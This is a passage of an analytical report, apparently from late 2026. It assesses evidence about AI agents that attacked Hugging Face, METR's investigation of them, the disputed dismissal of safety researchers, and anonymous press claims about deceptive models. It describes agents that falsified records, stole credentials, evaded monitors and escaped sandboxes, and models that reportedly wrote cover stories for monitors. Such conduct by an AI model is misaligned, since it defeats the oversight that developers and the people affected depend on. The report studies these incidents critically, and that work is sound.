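Future investigators could measure this weakness by adding transcripts with known deception and counting how many the analyst catches. They could also repeat the work with a model from another developer, which would be less likely to share Sol's biases. OpenAI might not want to send raw reasoning to a competitor, but it could run an open-weight model on its own servers. Human analysts would take far longer. METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but called a human investigation "completely infeasible" in the time available.

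### Comparing the two reports

The two reports are not fully independent. OpenAI drew partly on METR's investigation, and METR worked from OpenAI's data. METR also relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the break-in. It did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside its remit. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding of the incident.

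| Point | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to late July | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July |
| Main model | Internal research model | Internal model, about 95% of the agents |
| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | It might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks | Mainly to learn about the scorer |
| Credentials found on 10 July | 14 | Two working ones |
| Training of the internal model | For persistence and cooperation between agents, among other abilities | Partly redacted |
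| Break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July | Described | Out of scope |

The accounts may differ on the number of credentials for a simple reason. For example, the agent might have tested two first and posted the rest later. Outsiders cannot check this without the transcript. The accounts overlap on motive, since METR also found that many agents were trying to get solutions.

OpenAI called the internal model "pre-release" in July, according to Axios, but said in August that it had never intended to release the model. The two statements are compatible if "pre-release" meant only that the model was unreleased. METR repeated the August statement as OpenAI's claim and did not investigate whether the model might have influenced released products indirectly, for example by generating training data for them.

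METR and OpenAI each reported information that the other could not easily have supplied. METR could not have learned from its transcripts that on-call staff had let the hacking test continue in June, because that was a human decision. OpenAI could have analysed the agents' reasoning itself, but readers would then have had to trust the company's account of it. METR's account of the agents' motives and knowledge is more credible because people outside OpenAI had the raw text and read parts of it.

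In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed everything about the incident, even with both reports published.

### Was the investigation too narrow?

Critics argued that the team was too small and its remit too narrow for an incident this serious. Agents had been using message boards since May, and on 19 July they gained control of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, yet the investigators studied only one week in detail. They could not say whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how it had arisen. Some critics also objected that a model involved in the attack had analysed the evidence.

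Others questioned whether the investigation was independent at all. OpenAI could redact the report, and it controlled the data, the visits and the free use of its models. If it disliked the result, it could decline to invite anyone next time. One critic wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law require this after serious enough incidents.

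The results are the best argument for the quick investigation. METR published its report just over six weeks after Hugging Face shut the agents out. It had started while OpenAI was still investigating, so it could question researchers who were working on the incident at the time. After the first visit, METR asked for much broader data but offered to go ahead without it if the report explained the limits. OpenAI said gathering everything would take substantial extra time, but it later supplied most of what METR needed, and METR praised its openness.

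The narrow terms limited what METR could find out more than they weakened its findings. The report describes knowing violations and widespread attempts to falsify records, which OpenAI had an obvious interest in playing down. It also explains where the evidence is incomplete. But a credible account of one week can't replace an investigation of the months before it, and OpenAI's praise for outside scrutiny is no reason to think it can.

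Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. If she is right, the case for a second, longer investigation is stronger, because later incidents may leave less evidence to study.

### What METR would need to find the cause

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published its ideas for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. These researchers would need broad access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse training data.

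METR's report compares the questions in that proposal with those it could pursue at OpenAI. Together the two sources show how much of the plan it was able to carry out:

| What METR wanted | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Establish what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they collaborated or concealed anything | Yes, mainly for 7 to 13 July |
| Run the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
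| Analyse training data | No: the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| Find out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern | No |
| Find out whether the agents would do worse things in other circumstances | No |
| Have independent researchers lead or review the investigation | In part: they investigated the agents' behaviour but did not review OpenAI's own investigation |

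Being able to run the internal model would help most with separating the possible causes. The agents faced impossible tasks, expected a judge to read their transcripts and had hundreds of peers urging them on. Because these factors were all present at once, the transcripts cannot show whether any one of them would have been enough. With the model, researchers could repeat the test with only solvable tasks, tell the agents that nobody would read their transcripts, or remove the message board. If the cheating stopped after one of these changes, they would have a good idea of what had caused it.

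The agents' training could help explain why they turned to one another so readily. OpenAI says the internal model's agents had trained while the earlier message board and unintended internet access were available. If agents that used the board solved more tasks and earned more reward, training may have taught the model to look for such channels. Training records could show whether runs that used the board received higher rewards. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. One of its researchers suggested to METR that training in collaboration might explain why agents accepted assignments from strangers on the board.

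OpenAI locked the internal model away for safety reasons, which also prevented outsiders from running such experiments. In August it reported that it was keeping the saved versions in restricted storage, so investigators could still run the experiments if OpenAI gave them access.

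## Named insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic

At the start of October 2026, five weeks after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three then gave their side in public. Korbak says he had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation. Two researchers who resigned around that time, David Robinson of OpenAI and Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, also spoke publicly.

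All five used their own names, so readers can ask what each could have seen. Most of what they disclosed concerns how the companies behave or how dangerous the technology is, and they added almost nothing new about models deceiving people.

### The agreements of 2024

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left that April and refused to sign. AIWI, an initiative that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that he put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth. According to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, and only five of them had publicly confirmed their release.

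After the press reported the agreements, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity and released former staff from most of the non-disparagement terms. Kokotajlo kept his stake. He had exposed a company practice that anyone holding one of the agreements could confirm, but outsiders learned nothing about OpenAI's models from it. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work).

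Kokotajlo was also among the insiders behind the June 2024 "Right to Warn" open letter, which opposed broad confidentiality agreements and asked AI companies to be more open about risks. OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024) reports that the signatories included five former OpenAI researchers. Several current OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared reprisals.

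The letter pointed out that companies had only weak duties to share what they knew with governments, and none to share it with the public. It described no particular incident, an omission Platformer highlighted in the title of its article, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record. VentureBeat reported that, a week before the letter, OpenAI had announced a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators later asked OpenAI to describe its non-retaliation policies and say who receives whistleblowers' reports.

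### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had parted with three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to passages quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. For a week, readers had only this side of the story. For example, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed the result of OpenAI's internal investigation before any of the three had spoken.

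On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies, and each posted a personal account on X.

**Korbak** wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then walked him out. He said the only reason he got, and only orally, was how he had communicated with METR, and nobody told him what he had said or done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). He believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

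**Balesni** had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning monitorable. He wrote that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, board members and executives supported his outside contacts, he kept his managers informed, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

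**Wang** wrote that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and that the IT department did not act on her request to remove it. Her phone displayed the executive's inbox together with her own. By her account, which Financial Express gives in detail, she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

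OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it was very forgiving of mistakes made in good faith. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including outside assessors inside the company and a commitment to keep models monitorable. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds OpenAI's claim that the three broke its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

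Neither side has published the records that would test its account:

| Question | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | Records that could help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Korbak share too much with METR? | He believed he was following company policy | He broke clear rules | His messages to METR and the written rules in force at the time |
| Did Balesni have permission for his outside contacts? | Board members and executives supported them | He broke clear rules | His correspondence with those people |
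| Did Wang misuse the inbox? | No: she opened one email by accident and reported it | Its reply of 9 October does not mention the email | Her requests to IT and the inbox's access log |
| Was there a further breach? | The reasons they received do not add up | Yes, but it gave no details | The findings of the internal investigation |

OpenAI holds most of these records. METR should have its own copies of Korbak's messages, but it declined to comment to NPR. A company can have good reasons not to publish these records, such as protecting employees' privacy and the secrets in the messages. The researchers may be unable to publish them either, because posting the messages could be another breach of confidentiality.

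The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Both sides agree that OpenAI cited the handling of information as its reason for the dismissals, but they disagree about whether that was the real reason and whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says its policies were clear. The researchers say they acted within "the working norms of the time", as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, and that staff were working out procedures during an unprecedented investigation. Korbak could therefore have shared something the written rules forbade while believing that his job required it.

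A real violation would not rule out retaliation either, since a company can punish one employee for something it overlooks in others. To check, an investigator would need to see how OpenAI treated similar violations by staff who had not criticised it.

In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) noted that OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days after signing a White House accord that called for independent evaluators. But an investigation thorough enough to support three dismissals probably began before the signing, so the timing alone proves little. The three authors help whistleblowers professionally and openly took the researchers' side.

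In an earlier dispute, also unresolved, OpenAI reportedly dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for leaking. Aschenbrenner says he had already received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, according to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*. The resemblance between the two cases is a reason to investigate both, but the accounts are contested and do not corroborate each other.

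### What happened after October

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. It did not obviously do so, since it included METR in its November programme of embedded assessments, but all three researchers objected to the terms. Balesni recalled that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, despite Altman's promise. He asked colleagues why these conversations were necessary, and nobody had a good answer, according to thezvi.

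In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, also complained publicly. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reported his claim that OpenAI was limiting Apollo's assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented Apollo's initial access as the full scope and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither man identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders could not tell how much access OpenAI would allow.

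The dispute gives some support to Balesni's description of the negotiations, because Meinke works for a different organisation and was complaining about his own team's access. It does not bear on why OpenAI dismissed Balesni.

### Robinson and Coxon

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the time of the dismissals and explained why in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In his three and a half years there, he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. thezvi describes him as the lead writer of the GPT-6 Astra system card.

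Robinson argued that companies building such systems should work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. He also called for new science before anyone builds much more capable models. On The Ezra Klein Show, he said nobody yet knows how to align AI (make it reliably do what its developers intend), so more money and effort would not be enough.

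According to Mint, OpenAI responded that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and monitoring models earlier in training, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. The response did not address Robinson's point about expertise, which OpenAI could have rebutted by naming staff with the background he had failed to find. Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct".

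Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic knowledge from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He added that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press told him of their fears in private. The post drew more than 125 million views.

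Coxon was more restrained in his interview with Axios. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that pressure to race forces people to cut corners. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* also reported, but he worried about what the pressure might lead to. He also said that evaluation awareness had become a routine part of his work with models.

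### Facts about models, facts about companies, and judgements

The testimony looks thinner as evidence of deceptive AI once its claims are sorted by subject:

| Insider | New facts about model behaviour | Facts about company practice | Judgements of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | None | OpenAI tied departing employees' equity to their silence | OpenAI would not act responsibly around the time of AGI |
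| Right to Warn signatories | None | Confidentiality agreements kept staff from warning outsiders | AI companies do not take safeguards seriously enough |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | None: OpenAI had already reported Astra's lower monitorability | How OpenAI dismissed them and negotiated with outside auditors | Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% |
| Robinson | None in the passages that Mint and thezvi quoted | He knew of no colleague with experience in other high-risk industries | OpenAI is not careful enough |
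| Coxon | None: researchers had already published evidence that models recognise tests | Executives expressed fear in private; he saw no safety compromise at Anthropic | Both companies are gambling with people's lives |

Each of the five rows contains facts about a company and a judgement, but no new fact about how a model behaves. Coxon's remark on evaluation awareness comes closest. He reported first-hand that the behaviour turns up in everyday work at a developer, but he didn't name a model or say how often it happens.

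Some resignations contain even less information. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, said in February 2026 that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that he did not specify why he was leaving.

Confidentiality duties help to explain this pattern. An engineer can call the company reckless without revealing anything confidential. But suppose the engineer sees an internal model falsify a summary, and the system card omits the episode. A useful report would have to name the model, describe the test and quote the text, all of which the company can treat as confidential. Proving the claim would require a document, and sharing it could be another breach.

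OpenAI's change of policy in 2024 probably made this difference larger. The company gave up its non-disparagement terms, which restrict criticism. That made it safer for people to voice opinions, but not to publish what they had seen, which non-disclosure terms restrict. Before his dismissal, Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The reason OpenAI gave for dismissing him concerned information.

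The affair did produce a more specific claim, reported by The Information, that OpenAI's latest models used architectures that make their reasoning harder to monitor. Korbak, Balesni and Wang denied being the source. Named insiders have a strong reason to distance themselves from this kind of disclosure, even though outside researchers need it most.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal documents that, by AIWI's account, showed the company knew its products caused harm and concealed it. Her readers could examine the company's own words instead of relying on her judgement. None of the five people who spoke out in autumn 2026 is known to have published comparable documents.

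These people may not be hiding worse facts. Coxon said he had seen no safety compromise at Anthropic, and Robinson's main complaint was about expertise and culture, which he could describe without revealing secrets. Robinson would probably have known if OpenAI had left an important finding out of one of his 12 reports. He has not publicly alleged this, which is mildly reassuring, but his duty of confidentiality would cover an omitted finding.

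### What a name adds

A name allows readers to compare a claim with the speaker's job:

- Korbak dealt with METR directly, so he is a strong witness to what that work involved. He is a weaker one on why executives dismissed him, because he can only infer their motives.
- Robinson oversaw OpenAI's safety reports and could see how the company prepared for launches. He was less well placed to judge practices at its competitors.
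- Coxon trained models at both companies and could hear what colleagues said in private. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and a pretraining researcher does not necessarily see how deployed agents behave.

Named people also have more to lose if they are wrong. Korbak's statement that he received nothing in writing is precise enough that OpenAI could refute it by producing a letter. OpenAI did not contest it in its reply, which makes it more credible, though the company had also said it did not want a public back-and-forth. Predictions put a named person at less risk, since nobody can show that Coxon was wrong about the end of the decade until then.

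Readers can also examine financial interests. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he gains nothing if Anthropic's valuation rises. He still owns equity in OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. An OpenAI shareholder could profit from damaging Anthropic, but Coxon accused both companies. He also told Axios that the industry was too paranoid about OpenAI.

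### What it costs

Insiders who speak with this credibility put their money, reputations and jobs at risk. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth. Wang wrote that people inside OpenAI were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit her and her colleagues. AIWI's collection of cases includes Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla and was still out of work after winning two legal cases.

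AIWI also reports that the company changed something in each of its six named cases. These cases do not show how often disclosure works. AIWI chose its 22 published cases, 16 of them anonymous, from more than 70 it had reviewed, and cases in which nothing changed may be less likely to become well known or be selected.

Critics can also attack a named person's motives, for example by saying that a dismissed employee has a grievance or that someone who resigned may want attention. Some readers suspect that warnings of extinction help AI companies by making their products sound powerful, which may be why Coxon insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Achiam defended Robinson partly by saying that he had arrived without fixed opinions about existential risk and was not, as far as Achiam knew, an effective altruist (a member of a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe).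 Such facts can reveal a bias, but they cannot show whether OpenAI employs enough safety engineers.

### Those who leave are not a sample of the staff

People who resign in protest differ from their colleagues, sometimes long before they leave. When OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return. Transformer found that Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and two others who later left appeared not to have signed. Alarm among five former employees therefore doesn't show that most of the staff are alarmed.

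Employees who stay are not a neutral sample either. They have salaries and often unvested equity to protect, and some who share the critics' worries may believe they can do more good from inside. Thezvi noted that current OpenAI staff had not commented on the dismissals. They may have trusted the company's account or been afraid to contradict it.

Agreement from someone who stayed is more informative than one more resignation, because that person still depends on the company. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger and Achiam show that some senior people who stayed share the leavers' concerns, but they too chose to speak, and neither supplied a new case of a model deceiving anyone.

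Wang and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. As a rough measure of how far the concern extends, she guessed that the signers made up 8% to 10% of employees at the leading AI companies. The rest may have disagreed, not cared, never seen the petition or feared the consequences of signing.

Self-selection matters much more for some claims than for others. One former employee with a copy of the contract was enough to prove that OpenAI used non-disparagement agreements, however unrepresentative he was. Coxon's statement about what "the people building AI" believe is a claim about thousands of people, and he himself described differences among them. In the Turkish translation published in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks, whereas people at Anthropic understood them well and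 raced anyway. An outside body could test that difference by surveying technical staff anonymously, without asking anyone to risk their job.

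## Anonymous insiders in the press

The named critics of OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed almost nothing new about models deceiving people, but anonymous sources disclosed more. In September and November 2026, Madison Mills of Axios published two articles in which unnamed people described misbehaviour by models at both companies, including the claim about "cover stories". An insider who cannot safely publish a transcript can still describe it to a reporter, so anonymous reporting may be the only way some of this information becomes public. Readers then depend on how much the reporter tells them about what the sources saw.

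### The November report, claim by claim

Mills based her article of 24 November on more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates". People can know those debates well without having run a test or read a model's reasoning, and some of the sources did not work at either company.

| Claim | Details given | How the sources know | What the companies replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many employees think the internal models cannot be released safely | No number of employees, and no split between the companies | They know the internal debates | OpenAI has new safety requirements that could slow releases; Anthropic may slow down or hold back |
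| Internal models are far more powerful than released ones | Mathematical results from both companies | Partly public | No direct answer |
| The models are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests | No model, test, rate or document | Not stated | No direct answer |
| The most advanced models hide their reasoning or write cover stories | No model, test, rate or document | Unclear | No direct answer |
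| Executives may put profits before safety | No particular decision | Employees' fears | Anthropic may hold back "even when it costs us" |

The article is good evidence about opinion inside the companies, because employees are direct witnesses to what they and their colleagues think. Mills also spoke to people with different views. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

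Outsiders can check part of the claim about the models' power. Mills wrote that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model. A failure to control a model usually leaves no public evidence that outsiders can check in the same way, unless the model reaches someone else's computers, as happened at Hugging Face.

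The phrase "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control" could describe a model that ignores an instruction in 1% of runs or one that gets out of every test environment its developers build. Without details of the tests, readers cannot tell which the sources meant. The report of "more deception" in GPT-6.1 Astra has the same problem.

Mills attributed the claim about cover stories to both "researchers" and "sources" in a single sentence. The sources may be the researchers who saw the behaviour, or people repeating what researchers told them. The sentence also combines writing no reasoning with writing a false account of it to satisfy a monitor. Only the second is necessarily deception, because a model may write no reasoning simply because it doesn't need to, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra on some tasks.

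Even then, readers would need to know whether anyone had told the model to write a cover story. OpenAI told Astra to evade a monitor in several of its published tests. If the sources had a test like that in mind, the cover stories show that a model can write them, but not that it tends to. The claim that models write them "to satisfy human monitors" needs separate evidence, such as a comparison of runs in which the model did and did not expect someone to read its reasoning.

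The companies' quoted replies neither confirm nor deny the cover stories. OpenAI's spokesperson spoke about safety requirements. Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. A company that knew the claim was false would have a reason to deny it, but companies also avoid discussing unreleased products, so the lack of a denial is weak evidence either way.

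Two public statements make the November claim more plausible. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described the released Astra as better at avoiding monitoring, which is a loose summary of OpenAI's finding that Astra's chain of thought reveals less. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that checking models for alignment was "starting to get really hard", as quoted in Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026). Neither statement corroborates the claim, because neither mentions cover stories in the newer internal models, and the sources may have been influenced by the same published findings.

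Only one quotation in the article is about deception, and it concerns the future. A researcher told Mills that if developers make models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

Readers also cannot examine the anonymous sources' financial interests as they could Jacob Coxon's. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* notes that they fell below their initial price in early trading on the day the article appeared. Nothing shows that the article caused the fall. But some of the sources may own shares, and only Mills could have asked them whether they did.

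### Tens of thousands of incidents

Two months earlier, Mills (2026) had reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating that many incidents from recent months. She attributed the figure to "sources" without saying how many sources there were. An incident was any step by a model that "outside evaluators would consider problematic", a definition that depends on the judgement of people who may never have seen the incident.

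The total covers a wide range of behaviour:

- Models escaped sandboxes (closed test environments), bypassed guardrails, set up message boards, hijacked websites, wrote prompts for themselves or tried to get past monitors.
- Some attempts succeeded and others failed.
- Some incidents happened in the real world and others in internal tests, including tests in which staff were trying to make the model misbehave.

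Attempts to get past a monitor will often involve deception, but setting up a message board does not have to. The article gives no separate figure for either, so the total cannot be used as a count of deceptive acts.

Readers also don't know what investigators counted as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could be one incident, about 700 if they counted each agent that took part, or many thousands if they counted each action.

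The number of test runs matters just as much. According to Mills's sources, Anthropic and other companies each conduct hundreds of thousands of runs or more. The rate would be 4% if 20,000 incidents came from 500,000 runs, but 0.4% if they came from 5 million. For comparison, Mills cited Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reported that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in a test where it could not solve the task any other way.

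OpenAI told Axios it was pausing training of its most capable models, and Altman had said the company's review was slower than he would have liked. Anthropic had commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour. None of these statements is about the total. But the kinds of behaviour on the list match incidents that are already public, including one in which OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Outsiders can therefore be confident that such incidents happen, but not that there are tens of thousands of them.

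### How the claims changed as others repeated them

Two days after the November article, Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) attributed its main claim to more than two dozen "employees" of the two companies. Mills had written "sources" and made clear that some were outsiders. Novara Media also attributed the complaint that executives are out of touch to 24 sources, whereas Mills had attributed it to "multiple" employees. The headline presented the researcher's conditional prediction as something that will happen soon.

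IBTimes UK was more careful, noting that the employees were unnamed and that no executive had answered the allegation about profits. But it said the misleading explanations occurred "during safety tests", although Mills had not said this. It also quoted Representative Greg Casar, who said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". If the employees testified, lawmakers could ask each of them what they had seen.

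Mother Jones made the September report sound stronger in the title of its article and milder in the text. The title, *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* (2026), attributes to the companies a figure that came from anonymous sources. The text describes the incidents as behaviour the companies bring about for internal safety testing, whereas Mills, in Axios, had included incidents in the real world.

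The three outlets' accounts of the November claim all come from Mills's interviews, so the retellings add no evidence. Someone who reads all three may wrongly think that three newsrooms have confirmed the claim.

### A report that outsiders could partly check

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

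This claim is about a company's conduct, not deception by a model, but it shows what makes an anonymous report checkable. The report named a model and gave two lengths of time. Groups outside OpenAI had taken part in the tests, so they could say how much time they had been given.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given only older models a demanding test for misuse. Testers first train the model further to bring out a dangerous ability, such as helping with biological weapons. Anyone could also check the claim against OpenAI's public safety report for o3-mini, which, according to The Decoder, gave a result from this kind of test for GPT-4o but for no newer model.

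OpenAI's answers also narrowed the dispute. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. A former technical employee had criticised the company for testing intermediate versions of models. OpenAI replied that these were nearly identical to the final ones, a claim that someone with access to both versions could check.

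METR's statement supports only part of the report, although the AI Whistleblower Initiative writes that METR "corroborated" it. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it tested o3 "in a relatively short time" with simple agent set-ups, and that it would expect higher scores with more effort. METR knew first-hand how long its own test had taken, but it did not confirm that testing had fallen from months to days across OpenAI or that the company's own staff had too little time.

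METR's statement may not be fully independent either. The eight sources included someone who had tested o3, and readers cannot rule out that this person worked at METR. If so, the statement and part of the newspaper's evidence would have come from the same organisation. Anonymity therefore makes it harder to tell whether a second source corroborates the first, even when the second speaks openly.

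### What anonymous insiders usually disclose

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers 30 selected cases of anonymous disclosure from March 2025 to February 2026 and classifies 16 as related to AI safety. Seven of the 16 concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic.

None of the 16 summaries describes a model deceiving its developers. They cover what companies and their staff did, and some, such as the one on delays to OpenAI's Stargate data centre project, are only loosely related to safety. In one of the closest cases, Meta engineers said the company had submitted a specially optimised version of Llama 4 for benchmark tests instead of the one it released, which would be deception by Meta rather than by the model.

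The claims in Axios are therefore unusual, but the count ended months before Mills's articles, so such claims may have become more common since. Insiders may have said little about deceptive models because few of them see the evidence, or because developers had noticed fewer cases by early 2026.

AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers and selected these cases itself, as it did the named ones. Its account can overstate their effects. For example, it lists a French police raid on xAI's offices as a consequence of these disclosures because the raid came days after a Washington Post story, but the timing alone does not show that the story caused the raid.

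Another Meta case shows how much a document can strengthen an anonymous account. According to AIWI, an anonymous employee was the source for a Reuters report on a 200-page internal policy that allowed chatbots to engage children "romantically or sensually". Meta confirmed that the document existed and revised it, so readers did not need to know who the employee was or find a second source.

### Why many sources may be few observations

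The strength of evidence from more than two dozen sources depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose 20 employees read the same internal post about one test. If the post's author misread the transcript, all 20 will pass on the same mistake.

Statisticians can express this as an effective number of sources. Imagine that *n* people each estimate how often a model writes a cover story. Their estimates are equally reliable, each with an error of variance *v*, and the errors of any two people correlate at *r*. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of:

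*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

An average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would be as informative as the whole group:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation *r* | 8 sources are worth | 24 sources are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, tripling the number of sources from 8 to 24 barely raises the effective number of sources, which can never exceed 1/*r*, or 2 here.

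Nobody outside Axios can estimate *r* for Mills's sources, and perhaps Mills cannot either. There are reasons to think it is above zero. People worried enough to speak to a reporter may interpret ambiguous results in similar ways. Employees may also have less first-hand knowledge than outsiders assume. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed", and that they could never tell what the company had promised or whether it had followed through.

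The formula is only a rough guide here, since Mills's sources did not give numerical estimates and some pairs surely have more in common than others. But it suggests that a reporter could usefully ask how many separate tests the sources know about. If 24 sources belong to four teams of six, and each team knows about a different test and all its members repeat the same account, then each person's errors match those of 5 of the other 23. The average correlation is therefore 5/23, or about 0.22, and the formula gives an effective number of exactly four, one for each test.

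Readers would therefore learn more from the number of separate tests or transcripts behind a claim than from the number of people who repeated it. It would also help to know how many sources had read the reasoning themselves, whether the rest had heard about it from the same colleague, and whether anyone in a position to know had disagreed.

The claim could still be true even if the effective number is low. One reliable person who had read a model's cover story and checked it against the model's actions would be enough to establish that the deception happened. Showing that it happens often, or at both companies, would require more independent observations. The problem is smaller for claims about opinion, because 24 people who say they are worried are each reporting their own worry, even if they all became worried for the same reason.

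### How detail exposes a source

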